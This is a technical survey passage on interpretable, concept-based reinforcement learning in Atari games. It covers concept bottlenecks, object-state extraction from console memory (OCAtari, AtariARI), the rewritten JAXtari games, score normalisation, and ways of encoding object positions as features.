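# Object positions as concepts: interpretable reinforcement learning in Atari games

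## Atari agents, concepts and concept bottlenecks

Concept-based reinforcement learning methods train agents (programs that learn to act by trial and error) to choose actions using quantities a person can name and check. Much of the work uses Atari video games. The usual Atari agent is a neural network that turns screen images into joystick moves, and nobody can tell from its weights why it moved a paddle up rather than down. A concept-based agent first estimates the positions of the ball and paddles, then chooses its move from those positions alone. A person can check the positions and, in the more readable designs, follow the rule that turned them into a move.

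The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) wrapped an emulator of the console in a common interface for learning programs. The emulator produces 60 frames per second of play, each 160 pixels wide and 210 high, takes one of 18 joystick actions, and returns the change in the score. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, which must hold everything the game keeps track of, including a ball's position.

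### Reinforcement learning in Pong

Pong has two paddles and a ball. The agent moves the right-hand paddle, and a simple built-in program moves the left-hand one. A player scores a point by getting the ball past the other's paddle, and the game ends when one player reaches 21 points.

In reinforcement learning, the state, s, is the situation at one moment, which in Pong means where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. An action, a, is a joystick move, and the only ones that matter in Pong are up, down and staying put. After each action, the game moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is usually 0 but is +1 when the agent wins a point and −1 when it loses one. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to collect more reward.

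Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of waiting, and the sum of the shrunken rewards is the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and had their agents choose an action every fourth frame, or about 15 times a second. With these settings, a point earned two seconds later counts for 0.74 of a point earned now, and a point earned ten seconds later counts for 0.22.

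In the notation of *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026), the value V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and follows π afterwards. If the ball is heading for the top of the screen and the paddle is near the bottom, Q might be 0.6 for "up" and −0.7 for "down". An agent that knew Q exactly for the best possible policy would only have to take the action with the largest Q in each state.

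### What a pixel agent receives

A pixel agent is not given these positions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) established the usual way to prepare its input. They convert each screen to greyscale, shrink and crop it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stack the last four screens. The stack is needed because velocity, such as the direction a ball is moving, can't be determined from a single frame. *Learning to Play* (2026) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe essentially the same preparation.

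The input is therefore 28,224 brightness values. In the 2013 design, two layers of small image filters and a layer of 256 units turn these values into one number per action. The network has roughly 680,000 adjustable weights, none of which is labelled as representing the ball.

Two training algorithms recur in this field. Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a network to estimate Q for every action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly and uses a clipped objective to remove the incentive for large changes in a single update.

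Pixel agents play Pong very well. The 2013 DQN finished on average 20 points ahead, where random play finished 20.4 behind.

### Concepts and the bottleneck

A concept is a quantity or property that a person can name and check, such as the height of the ball or the vertical distance from paddle to ball. That distance is a relational concept because it is computed from two objects. Raman and colleagues treat every concept as a yes-or-no question about the state. In *LICORICE*, a method for training concept-based agents from few labels, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) instead describe Pong with seven concepts that each take many values. Those seven become 1,848 concepts when rewritten as yes-or-no questions.

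A concept bottleneck is a layer of concepts through which all information must pass on its way from the input to the action. It splits the policy in two:

policy(s) = f(g(s))

The concept predictor, g, maps the screen to concept values. The action selector, f, maps these values to an action and has no other input.

Concept bottlenecks came from image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the idea and first studied it systematically in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though they trace it back to 2009 work on recognising faces and animals. One of their networks graded arthritis from knee x-rays. It first predicted ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then predicted the grade from those ten numbers. Another predicted 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and used them to identify its species out of 200. The best bottleneck models had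 a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network on the x-rays (0.418 against 0.441), but misclassified more of the birds (19.9% against 17.5%).

A concept bottleneck allows concept intervention, which means replacing a concept value by hand and seeing what happens to the output. If a radiologist can tell that a supposed bone spur is a smudge on the film, she sets that value to zero and the grade changes accordingly. This only works if the network computes its answer from the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues point out that if a network predicts concepts only as a side output, editing them doesn't change its answer. A network that uses both the concepts and a direct path from the image is not much better, since no one can change a single concept in isolation.

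Using concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning raised new difficulties. A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, but an agent produces its own as it plays, often millions, and the mixture shifts as it improves. Ye and colleagues note that earlier methods assumed a correct concept label for every picture. Games also depend more on relations between objects than on the attributes of a single object. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a second layer. Its agents, called SCoBots, start from an object state, a list of the objects on screen with their type, position, size and similar properties. They compute distances, speeds and other relations from that list, and use these to choose an action.

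### Built-in and after-the-fact explanation

In an example frame of Pong, the ball is 80 pixels from the top of the screen, the agent's paddle is at 110 and the opponent's paddle is at 82. The agent moves up. The agent's design determines what people can learn about why it made that move.

| Agent | Input | What a person can obtain as the reason for "up" |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel agent | Four grey frames | A number for each action, plus a heat map made afterwards that is bright on the ball and both paddles |
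| Concept bottleneck, neural network as action selector | Four grey frames, reduced to 80, 110 and 82 | The three values, and the new action when someone changes one of them |
| Concept bottleneck, decision tree as action selector | Four grey frames, reduced to 80, 110 and 82 | A chain of comparisons, for example "own paddle more than 15 pixels below the ball, so up" |

The heat map is an explanation fitted afterwards to a finished network. The chain of comparisons is built in, because it is the computation that produced the move. (An object-state agent, which receives object states in place of images, can fall on either side of this line: its input is readable, but a neural network may still do the choosing.)

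Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the general case for models that are interpretable by design. She argues that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be equivalent to the network and could replace it. Any explanation fitted to a network is therefore wrong for some inputs, and its user does not know which. She also objects that heat maps show which part of an image affects the output but not what the network does with it. In her example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much the same. Rudin had courts and hospitals in mind, but her argument about fidelity does not depend on the stakes, so it also applies to Atari games.

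Researchers can also test such maps in Atari, because they can rearrange the game. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this with Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and heat maps light up around it. This was often interpreted as a sign that the agents had learned to aim at the tunnel. When the researchers mirrored the wall so that the tunnel lay on the other side, the bright patch did not follow it. They also collected 46 claims about agents that others had drawn from heat maps, and found that only three came with any further experimental evidence. They advised using the maps to find hypotheses and testing those hypotheses some other way.

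In Pong, Blüml and colleagues report that trained pixel agents infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, even though heat maps of such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found this shortcut by reading a SCoBot's decision tree, which compared the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. In the frame above, the shortcut and sensible play both lead to the action "up".

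However, a bottleneck does not guarantee that the concepts it shows are the real reason for an action. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. This evidence came from after-the-fact methods, so it shares some of their weakness. A related problem is concept leakage, where the concept layer passes the action selector information that is not part of the concepts' stated meaning. For example, a predictor's value for "ball height" could be right to the nearest pixel while its decimals vary with the opponent's position. The action selector could use those decimals, and a person reading "80" would not know. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), leakage undermines both the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of interventions.

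### Comparing scores across games

None of this is worth much if readable agents play badly, so the literature needs a common scale. Raw scores will not do: 20 is superb in Pong and dismal in Seaquest, where people score in the thousands. The human-normalised score rescales each game so that random play is 0 and a human reference is 1, or 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

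In Delfosse and colleagues' Pong results, a SCoBot averages 17.5, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human reference. The SCoBot therefore scores 38.2 points above random play and the human reference 35.3, which gives the SCoBot a normalised score of 108%. Their pixel agent, trained with PPO for the same number of frames, averages 16.4, a normalised score of 105%.

The percentage depends on the human reference player. Mnih and colleagues used a player whose median result, after about two hours of practice, was −3. The same 17.5 would be 218% against that player and the random baseline they used. Human-normalised scores from papers with different reference players are therefore not directly comparable.

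A plain mean over games can also mislead. The human reference in Boxing is 4.3 points, so the SCoBot's 69 points give a human-normalised score of about 1,640%, while its score in Seaquest is 12%. The mean of the two is 826%, which describes neither. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores of all training runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For eight runs scoring 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.4 and 16.4, the mean is 2.8 and the interquartile mean is 1.0. The median would also resist the outlier, but it barely uses the size of the scores and needs many more runs to distinguish two algorithms. Most studies have between three and ten runs. However, the interquartile mean doesn't reflect how badly the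 worst quarter of runs perform.

### Who or what supplies the concepts?

In the x-ray study, radiologists had assessed the films for the ten findings, and Koh and colleagues used those assessments as their concept labels. For Atari agents, supplying the concepts involves three separate tasks. Someone has to choose the concepts, and according to *CausalXRL* (2026), a domain expert does this in most existing formulations. Something also has to provide correct values while the concept predictor is learning, and then provide values during play, when there may be no one to ask.

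Published agents differ in whether they have to extract object positions from the screen. For Pong and Boxing, Ye and colleagues took their training labels from the console's memory, but the finished agent has to predict the concepts from the screen. They also tried labelling with GPT-4o, a vision-language model, which was good enough in some environments but not in others. Delfosse and colleagues assumed that a working object detector already existed and gave their SCoBots object states derived from memory throughout, so the agent that scored 108% in Pong did not have to locate the ball on the screen.

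Results from 2013 already showed how much an agent's score can depend on being given information about objects. Mnih and colleagues compared their network with two versions of an older evolutionary method. The version with a hand-made detector, which supplied the types and locations of objects, scored 19 in its best game of Pong. The version with only a colour-coded map of the screen scored −16 in its best game. So when a concept-based agent scores well, it matters how well it would score from pixels alone, without a simulator supplying the concepts.

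## Which environments supply their own concepts

A simulator can supply an agent's concepts only if it meets four conditions. While running, it must store the quantities that serve as concepts. Someone must be able to work out how the program encodes them. The objects must be few and of known types, so that they fit in a list of fixed length. The list must contain enough information for the agent to play well.

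Pong supplies its own concepts. The console has to keep the positions of the ball and paddles in memory to draw them, only three objects move, and their positions in two successive frames show where the ball is heading. Many games are less convenient. In Asteroids, rocks break into fragments when shot, so the number of objects keeps changing. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders, the game stores the player's height partly as a category rather than a number of pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, the memory contains no map of the maze, so the walls can't be read from it. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulties with Kangaroo and Ms. Pac-Man and introduces a tool of the same name for extracting object states from Atari games.

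### Eight environments compared

Researchers also test concept-based agents on simulators outside Atari. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. MiniGrid is a family of small grid worlds that includes DoorKey and DynamicObstacles. In DoorKey, the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. In DynamicObstacles, it has to reach the goal without hitting two moving balls. A glucose-control simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the agent chooses the patient's insulin dose every five minutes.

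| Environment | What the simulator can supply | Where the values come from | What is missing or unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart position and velocity, pole angle and angular velocity | Source code | Nothing: these four numbers are the whole state |
| DoorKey | Positions of agent, key and door; agent's direction; whether the door is open; which neighbouring cells are free | Source code | Nothing needed for play |
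| DynamicObstacles | Positions of agent and both obstacles; agent's direction; which neighbouring cells are free | Source code | Nothing needed for play |
| Pong | Ball, both paddles, scores | Console memory | The list can include a ball that is not on the screen |
| Boxing | Both boxers, scores, clock | Console memory | Positions can differ from the screen by more than 5 pixels |
| Kangaroo | Player, child, monkeys, coconuts, fruit, bell, ladders, platforms | Console memory, plus constants for the ladders | Height needs special decoding |
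| Ms. Pac-Man | Player, ghosts, fruit, lives, score | Console memory | Maze walls and pellets |
| Glucose control | Six features covering glucose level and trend, carbohydrates, active insulin and recent doses | The simulator's normal output | No image, so nothing to learn about seeing |

The Atari rows describe OCAtari's lists as they were at publication. Ye and colleagues give the concepts for CartPole and the MiniGrid tasks, and Raman and colleagues describe the glucose simulator.

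The third column greatly affects how far the labels can be trusted. A MiniGrid program stores the agent's grid column in a variable, so the label can be looked up and is correct by definition. Ye and colleagues call such labels noiseless. Atari labels depend on someone's reconstruction of how a game uses its memory. For Boxing, Ye and colleagues took positions from OCAtari and acknowledge a small amount of noise. For Pong, they used seven features reverse-engineered for an earlier project, VIPER.

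Ye and colleagues also tested whether these concepts give an agent enough information to play well. They trained PPO agents directly on the concept labels, which removes any error in reading the screen. The agents scored 500 in CartPole, 0.97 in DoorKey, 0.91 in DynamicObstacles, 21 in Pong, which is a perfect score, and 86 in Boxing, where 100 is a knockout. A good action selector can therefore do well with these concepts.

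However, a value can be easy to read from a program but hard to infer visually. Raman and colleagues trained concept predictors on yes-or-no versions of the concepts. The predictors were at least 95% accurate in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing but only 85% accurate in CartPole, because velocities were hard to predict even though the source code gives them exactly. In the glucose simulator, accuracy was 100% because the agent's ordinary input already consists of the six features.

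### AtariARI's annotated bytes

The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers read the console's 128 bytes of memory after every step, but it doesn't include labels for what each byte represents. Agents can learn from the raw bytes, and researchers had trained some this way by 2016. This doesn't make the agents interpretable, because the bytes mix positions with timers, display data and values that encode several facts at once.

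Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) labelled the useful RAM bytes for 22 games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They worked from commented disassemblies, listings of a game's machine code with notes on what each part does. After finding and verifying the byte for a variable, they could attach its value to every frame the emulator produced. They called the result the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, or AtariARI, and used it to test how much of the game state a network's internal representation captures.

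AtariARI has 308 labels. Pong has six: one for the agent's paddle, one for the opponent's, two for the ball and two for the scores. Breakout has 35, most of which record whether a particular brick is still there. Asteroids has 41, mostly for the positions of objects other than the player's ship and its shots.

These labels fall short of an object state in two ways. First, AtariARI returns the number stored in the byte, which may not give the object's screen position because a game may add an offset when it draws the object. Second, some objects have no label. In River Raid, AtariARI covers the player's jet, its missile and the fuel gauge, but not the enemy ships, helicopters or bridges. Delfosse and colleagues judged the labels sufficient for play in 16 of the 22 games.

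### How OCAtari extracts objects

OCAtari lists the objects in each frame. Each entry gives the object's category, horizontal and vertical position, width, height and colour. Some entries have an extra property, such as the direction a skier is facing. Users can leave out the score, the remaining lives and other displays.

The tool has two ways of producing this list. Its vision extraction method searches the image for known colours. Atari programmers had little memory, so most objects come in a small set of fixed colours. Where two objects share a colour, the method also uses their location. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the scores are both orange, but the paddle stays between the white lines at the top and bottom of the court, while the scores are outside them.

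Its RAM extraction method reads the same information from memory. The researchers had to work out a decoder for each game, which took four steps:

1. A person, a random agent or a trained DQN plays the game while the colour filter records the position of every object.
2. A script measures the correlation between each object property, such as the ball's height, and each of the 128 bytes.
3. The researchers change a promising byte and watch what happens on the screen.
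4. They write a formula that turns the relevant bytes into the position, size and category of an object.

Changing the byte is important because a correlation can mislead. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the byte for the paddle's height should also correlate with the ball's height. Overwriting that byte moves the paddle but not the ball.

The formula can be very simple. If a byte is 130 when the ball is 81 pixels from the left edge, 131 when it is 82 pixels away, and so on, the decoder only has to subtract 49. River Raid takes more work because the game stores some positions as an anchor point in a grid plus an offset from that point. Kangaroo needs a rule for converting categories into heights. In several games, a single byte contains an object's orientation, offset and category, and the decoder has to separate them. It may also need to check whether an object still exists,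 because a destroyed enemy's last position can stay in memory.

At publication, RAM extraction covered 44 games and vision extraction covered 46. RAM extraction was about 50 times faster on average, because the memory decoder performs a few arithmetic operations while the colour filter searches the image once for every category of object. The difference adds up over the millions of frames needed to train an agent.

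### How well the two methods agree

Delfosse and colleagues tested the memory decoder by comparing it with the colour filter. They let random and trained agents play each game for 500 frames and counted an object as correct if the two methods placed its centre within 5 pixels of each other. Precision is the share of objects in the memory-based list that the colour filter also found. Recall is the share of objects found by the colour filter that were also in the memory-based list. The F1 score combines the two:

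F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over all games, F1 was 91.3% with random agents and 89.7% with DQN agents. These averages include score digits and other displays that rarely move, so they can be high even when F1 is lower for the objects that matter for play. In Pong, for example, the average with a DQN agent was 96.5%, but F1 for the ball was ten points lower.

| Object, with a DQN agent playing | Precision | Recall | F1 |
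|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: ball | 76.0% | 100% | 86.4% |
| Pong: agent's paddle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pong: opponent's paddle | 92.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Boxing: agent's boxer | 80.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Boxing: opponent | 79.8% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Kangaroo: player | 88.0% | 91.7% | 89.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man: player | 94.8% | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man: ghosts | 61.3% | 98.3% | 75.5% |

Recall for the Pong ball is 100%, so whenever the colour filter found a ball, the memory-based list had one nearby. But about a quarter of the balls in the memory-based list had no counterpart on the screen. These figures don't suggest that the decoder puts the ball in the wrong place, because that would lower recall as well as precision. The same pattern has a known cause for the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, which blink and can overlap with other objects. The colour filter misses a ghost in any frame where the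 game doesn't draw it, while the memory still contains its position.

Other disagreements have similar causes. Many games briefly freeze the picture after the player dies and stop drawing some objects, although the memory doesn't change. Demon Attack and Yars' Revenge make objects invisible instead of deleting them. The colour filter can also mistake explosion debris for an object. Delfosse and colleagues kept blinking and hidden objects in the memory-based list so that objects could be followed over time, although this lowers precision somewhat.

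In Boxing, precision and recall for the agent's boxer are identical, which suggests that both methods usually found one boxer but that their positions for him differed by more than 5 pixels in about a fifth of the frames. This is more than the "small amount of noise" that Ye and colleagues mention, although the colour filter could be at fault.

The test therefore measures agreement between the two methods, neither of which provides the true answer. The methods are also not independent, because the researchers used the colour filter to find the right bytes. If the filter consistently placed an object two pixels too far left, the decoder could have the same error and the test would not reveal it. Such an error would hardly matter to an agent, which would learn to play with the shifted position, but it would matter more to someone checking a concept predictor pixel by pixel.

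### JAXtari's rewritten games

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided decoding in *JAXtari* by rewriting 45 games from scratch in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). JAXtari's version of Pong keeps the paddle positions, the ball's velocity and the scores as named variables. At each step, the program computes the next state from the current state and an action. The object state is a selection of the named variables, so nobody has to guess what a byte means.

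Rewriting a game also provides some information missing from the original memory. In the original Kangaroo, the ladders never move and the memory doesn't contain their positions. OCAtari still lists the ladders, presumably because its decoder fills in constants. In JAXtari, the ladder positions are values in the program that a researcher can read and change.

The rewritten games run much faster. On a set of 15 games, JAXtari reached at least a million steps per second on a single GPU, compared with at most 360,000 for the fastest emulator-based alternative, which ran on two server processors with 128 cores in total. Using object states increases this advantage because the program can skip drawing the picture, which the original emulator cannot do. Simple games such as Pong and Freeway then exceeded 100 million steps per second.

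Training speeds up less because it also involves updating the agent's network. PPO agents took an average of 32 minutes to train for 100 million steps from pixels and 8 minutes from object states. At the usual 15 actions per second, 100 million steps would be about 77 days of continuous play.

A rewritten game may differ slightly from the original, so Delfosse and colleagues checked JAXtari in four stages. A language-model agent first read the documentation and the original manuals and wrote a specification of each game's actions, object behaviour and scoring. A second agent compared the specification with the code, looking for rules missing from the code and for code that no rule explained. People then reviewed the results and played the original alongside the new version wherever the code did something unexplained. Finally, the researchers trained PPO agents on both versions with the same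 settings and compared their learning curves.

In Frostbite, for example, the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo out of 15 blocks. Pressing the fire button reverses a floe's direction but removes one block. The second agent noticed that in the JAXtari code, reversals stopped removing blocks once the igloo was complete, an exception that was not in the specification. A person tested the original game and found the same behavior.

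These checks are good at catching missing or invented rules but less likely to catch small differences in timing or collision handling, and Delfosse and colleagues accept that some may remain. The learning curves are also a fairly loose test. Pixel agents learned similarly in both versions and reached final scores of the same order of magnitude, but one score could still be several times the other. The researchers also don't expect an agent trained on one version to work on the other without further training. A score from JAXtari's Pong is therefore not directly comparable with a score from the original, even though the two games have the same rules. JAXtari also covers fewer games than the 57 that Atari studies typically use.

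### When the simulator reveals more than the screen

An object state can contain facts that the screen doesn't show. Whether an agent that receives such a fact is still playing the same game depends on which fact it is.

A blinking ghost is a mild case, because a person who saw it a moment ago knows roughly where it is now, and a pixel agent that receives the last four frames might too. Reading the position from the game's memory saves the agent some work but gives it little information that it could not have worked out. The same is true when one fish passes behind another in Fishing Derby.

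The problem is more serious in Demon Attack, because the game can store an enemy's position before the enemy appears on screen. An agent that receives this position could dodge an enemy that no human player would know about. Delfosse and colleagues looked for bytes that indicate whether an object is active, so that OCAtari could leave out the inactive ones. This improved the match between the memory-based list and the screen in Demon Attack, but the problem remained in Yars' Revenge, where fewer than half of the listed shield blocks matched one on the screen when a random agent played.

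A rewritten game could reveal even more. JAXtari's full state includes counters for when objects will reappear and the key used to generate random numbers. An agent with that key could in principle predict every random event. JAXtari's object-state wrapper prevents this by passing on only the objects on the screen and hiding internal variables such as the counters. The designers chose this restriction, and a researcher who bypassed the wrapper would change the task without changing its name.

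The rules and scoring are the same in all these cases, but the best possible policy may differ. An agent that knows when and where an enemy will appear can achieve scores that no agent could achieve from the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the object-state agent is at a disadvantage because it doesn't receive the walls and pellets that a pixel agent can see. A comparison between an object-state agent and a pixel agent therefore combines the benefit of having objects listed with the effect of having different information.

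OCAtari's colour filter offers a way to separate them because it lists only what the game has drawn. A researcher could run the same trained agent with each extraction method and measure how much the score changes. This would be slow for training but practical for a few hundred test games.

Hidden objects also cause problems for an agent that has to predict its concepts from the screen. If the label gives the position of a ghost that the game hasn't drawn, the concept predictor can only extrapolate from earlier frames. Some of its measured error will then come from frames that don't show the ghost.

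### Without a simulator

Most tasks outside games have no memory to decode for concept labels. Ye and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example where these labels aren't automatically available. People cannot label every state an agent visits in training, and each query to a vision-language model takes time and money.

In Ye and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's labels were wrong about 13% of the time in DynamicObstacles, 30% in DoorKey, 82% in Boxing and 88% in Pong, averaged over the concepts. Scoring explains part of this spread. A position in DynamicObstacles has only three possible values, while the ball's horizontal position in Pong has 176. GPT-4o had to get the Pong position exactly right, but in Boxing an answer within 5 pixels counted as correct. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

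Besides labels, a simulator gives researchers something to check a concept predictor against. Without it, they can only compare one estimate with another, as in the test of OCAtari's two methods. A simulator also lets researchers change a variable and watch the result, which is how Delfosse and colleagues confirmed what each byte did. Researchers can also use it to put an agent into a situation of their choosing. When the OCAtari team collected a dataset of labelled frames, their agents were too weak to reach the later levels of Kangaroo and Montezuma's Revenge, so the team edited the memory to start the agents there.

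The glucose simulator looks like an exception because its six features are quantities doctors already use, and Raman and colleagues present it as a real-world healthcare environment. But the simulator has a complete record of every meal and dose, down to the minute. With a real patient, someone would have to record these, and the agent would have to cope with whatever they forgot.

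## How object positions become features an agent can use

An object state is a list of objects, but the networks and decision trees that choose actions take a row of numbers. The simplest conversion writes out the x and y position of every object in a fixed order, for the current and previous frames. For the three moving objects in Pong, this gives 12 numbers, compared with 28,224 for a pixel agent. In the OCAtari paper, PPO agents trained on such vectors in eight games played about as well as agents trained on pixels.

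Every number in the vector is readable, but few good decisions depend on only one coordinate. A paddle at height 110 may need to move up, move down or stay still, depending on the ball's position and direction.

### A worked example from Pong

The positions in this example are invented. Between two frames the ball moves from (100, 80) to (104, 84), where the first number counts pixels from the left edge and the second counts pixels from the top. The agent's paddle stands at x = 140, y = 110. To find out where the ball will reach the paddle's column, the agent needs three steps:

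1. velocity = (104 − 100, 84 − 80) = (4, 4) pixels per frame
2. frames until arrival = (140 − 104) / 4 = 9
3. height on arrival = 84 + 9 × 4 = 120

The paddle therefore has to move down 10 pixels.

A single frame is not enough to find this answer. If the ball were at the same spot but rising at the same speed, it would arrive at height 48, and the paddle would have to move up 62 pixels. If the ball were moving left, the paddle would have nothing to intercept yet. The rule "move towards the ball" first sends the paddle the wrong way here, because the ball is 26 pixels above the paddle now but will arrive below it. A fast paddle can still recover in the nine frames it has.

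The calculation also magnifies small errors. If the agent misreads the ball's earlier height as 81 instead of 80, the vertical velocity becomes 3 and the predicted arrival height becomes 111. A one-pixel error in one frame shifts the prediction by nine pixels, and the paddle now seems almost in the right place. Exact positions from the console's memory avoid this problem, but an agent that estimates positions from the screen will face it.

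### Relation functions

A neural network given the 12 coordinates has to learn something like these three steps by trial and error. The alternative is to compute useful quantities beforehand and pass them on as concepts. Delfosse and colleagues did this in their SCoBots with relation functions, each taking a fixed number of objects and returning one or more values.

| Relation | What the function computes | Value in the example |
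|---|---|---|
| Directed distance | Gap between two objects along each axis | Ball 36 pixels left of the paddle and 26 above it |
| Distance | Length of the straight line between two objects | 44.4 pixels |
| Velocity | Change in an object's position since the last frame | (4, 4) for the ball |
| Speed | Length of that change | 5.7 pixels per frame |
| Path intersection | Projection of one object onto another's path, at a right angle | (135, 115) |
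| Centre | Midpoint between two objects | (122, 97) |
| Colour | Name of the object's colour | White for the ball |

A concept's name isn't enough to understand it. The path intersection, for example, is defined as the point where the ball's path comes closest to the paddle's centre, which is (135, 115). A reader might instead expect the point where the ball reaches the paddle's column, which is (140, 120). Aiming for 115 would leave the paddle's centre five pixels short of the ball, but the paddle is probably tall enough to hit it anyway.

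The number of concepts grows quickly with the number of objects. A function of one object adds values for every object, but a function of two objects adds values for every pair, and n objects form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose that each object has seven values (its positions in two frames, its velocity and its speed) and each pair has five (directed distance, distance and centre). The total is:

7n + 5n(n − 1)/2

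This gives 36 values for 3 objects, 295 for 10 and 2,385 for 30.

SCoBots took 7.5 hours to train on average, compared with 10.8 hours for pixel agents. But in games with many objects, such as Kangaroo, a SCoBot with the full set of concepts took longer than a pixel agent, because the software computed the concept values one after another on an ordinary processor. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added a function that keeps only the objects closest to the player (two in Kangaroo and four in Freeway) and removed other concepts by hand.

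The functions compute these relations from coordinates the agent already has, so the relations add no information. They matter most for the readable policies, because a decision tree that compares one value at a time with a constant cannot compute the difference between two coordinates, while a neural network can.

### Numbers, categories and thresholds

After choosing a quantity, the designer has to decide how to represent it. The ball's height relative to the paddle could be a continuous number (−26), a discrete category from a fixed list of possible heights, or a set of answers to threshold questions such as "Is the ball more than 20 pixels above the paddle?"

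Whether a concept is continuous or discrete affects how its predictor learns. Ye and colleagues treat the four CartPole concepts as continuous and train the predictor to minimise the squared error, so a near miss adds little to the error. Their Pong concepts are discrete, so the predictor gives each category a probability, and training raises the probability of the correct one. A guess that is one pixel off then counts as just as wrong as one that is 100 pixels off.

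| Pong concept | Frames needed | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's height relative to the agent's paddle | 1 | 176 |
| Ball's horizontal position | 1 | 88 |
| Ball's vertical velocity | 2 | 176 |
| Ball's horizontal velocity | 2 | 176 |
| Paddle's velocity | 2 | 176 |
| Paddle's acceleration | 3 | 352 |
| Paddle's jerk | 4 | 704 |

Jerk is the change in acceleration. If the paddle's heights in four frames are 100, 101, 104 and 110, its velocities are 1, 3 and 6, its accelerations are 2 and 3, and its jerk is 1. Each subtraction roughly doubles the range of possible results, which is why the figures rise from 176 to 352 to 704.

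These add up to 1,848 yes-or-no concepts. Each value becomes its own question, such as "Is the ball exactly 26 pixels above the paddle?", and exactly seven of the answers are "yes" in any frame. Jerk accounts for 38% of the concepts. A person can check a jerk value by hand from four frames, but few people would give it as their reason for moving a paddle.

The list leaves out the opponent's paddle, so an agent that uses only these concepts can't infer the ball's height from that paddle. The list also leaves out the vertical position of the agent's own paddle.

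Raman and colleagues instead use thresholds, with concepts such as "Ball Velocity X < −1". Their 228 Pong concepts come from the heights of both paddles, the ball's position and velocity, the velocity of the opponent's paddle, and the offsets between the paddles and the ball. Thresholds preserve the order of values. Heights of −26 and −27 get the same answer on nearly every threshold concept, whereas in the exact-value version no concept is true of both. However, the agent can't distinguish two values that fall between the same pair of thresholds.

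Threshold answers also constrain one another. In CartPole, a cart to the right of the second position threshold must also be to the right of the first. CartPole has two thresholds each for the cart's position and the pole's angle, and four each for the two velocities, which makes 12 yes-or-no concepts. Two thresholds divide a quantity into three intervals and four divide it into five, so at most 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225 of the 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of answers can occur.

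The difference is far larger in Pong. The 228 concepts could form 2²²⁸ patterns, but Raman and colleagues found only 1,951 in 200,000 steps of play. Some patterns are physically impossible, and a trained agent keeps returning to similar situations. A table with one action for each observed pattern would reproduce a policy based on these concepts over those steps, but it would be too long to read comfortably, and a different policy might encounter patterns that aren't in the table.

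The form of the concepts also affects how much extra information can pass through the bottleneck. Ye and colleagues' predictor picks the most probable category for each discrete concept, and the action selector receives only that choice. Raman and colleagues pass on the predictor's raw scores without rounding them to yes or no, to preserve information. Scores of 2.1 and 5.3 are then different inputs, although both mean "yes". This leaves room for concept leakage that rounding would mostly remove.

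### Absolute and relative coordinates

A position also needs a reference point. OCAtari measures from the top left corner of the screen, and most agents that use object states have kept this convention. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested measuring positions from an object in the game instead.

Their method is called ORCA, short for Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor. The designer chooses one object as the anchor, which in Atari is usually the one the player controls. ORCA then makes two subtractions for each object:

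relative position = object's position − anchor's position

relative velocity = object's velocity − anchor's velocity

In the Pong example, the ball's relative position is (104 − 140, 84 − 110) = (−36, −26). Its relative velocity is (4, 4) if the paddle is still and (4, 2) if the paddle is moving down at 2 pixels per frame. The paddle's own relative position and velocity are always (0, 0).

These coordinates stay the same when the whole scene shifts. If every object moves by the same amount b, the new relative position is:

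(p + b) − (a + b) = p − a

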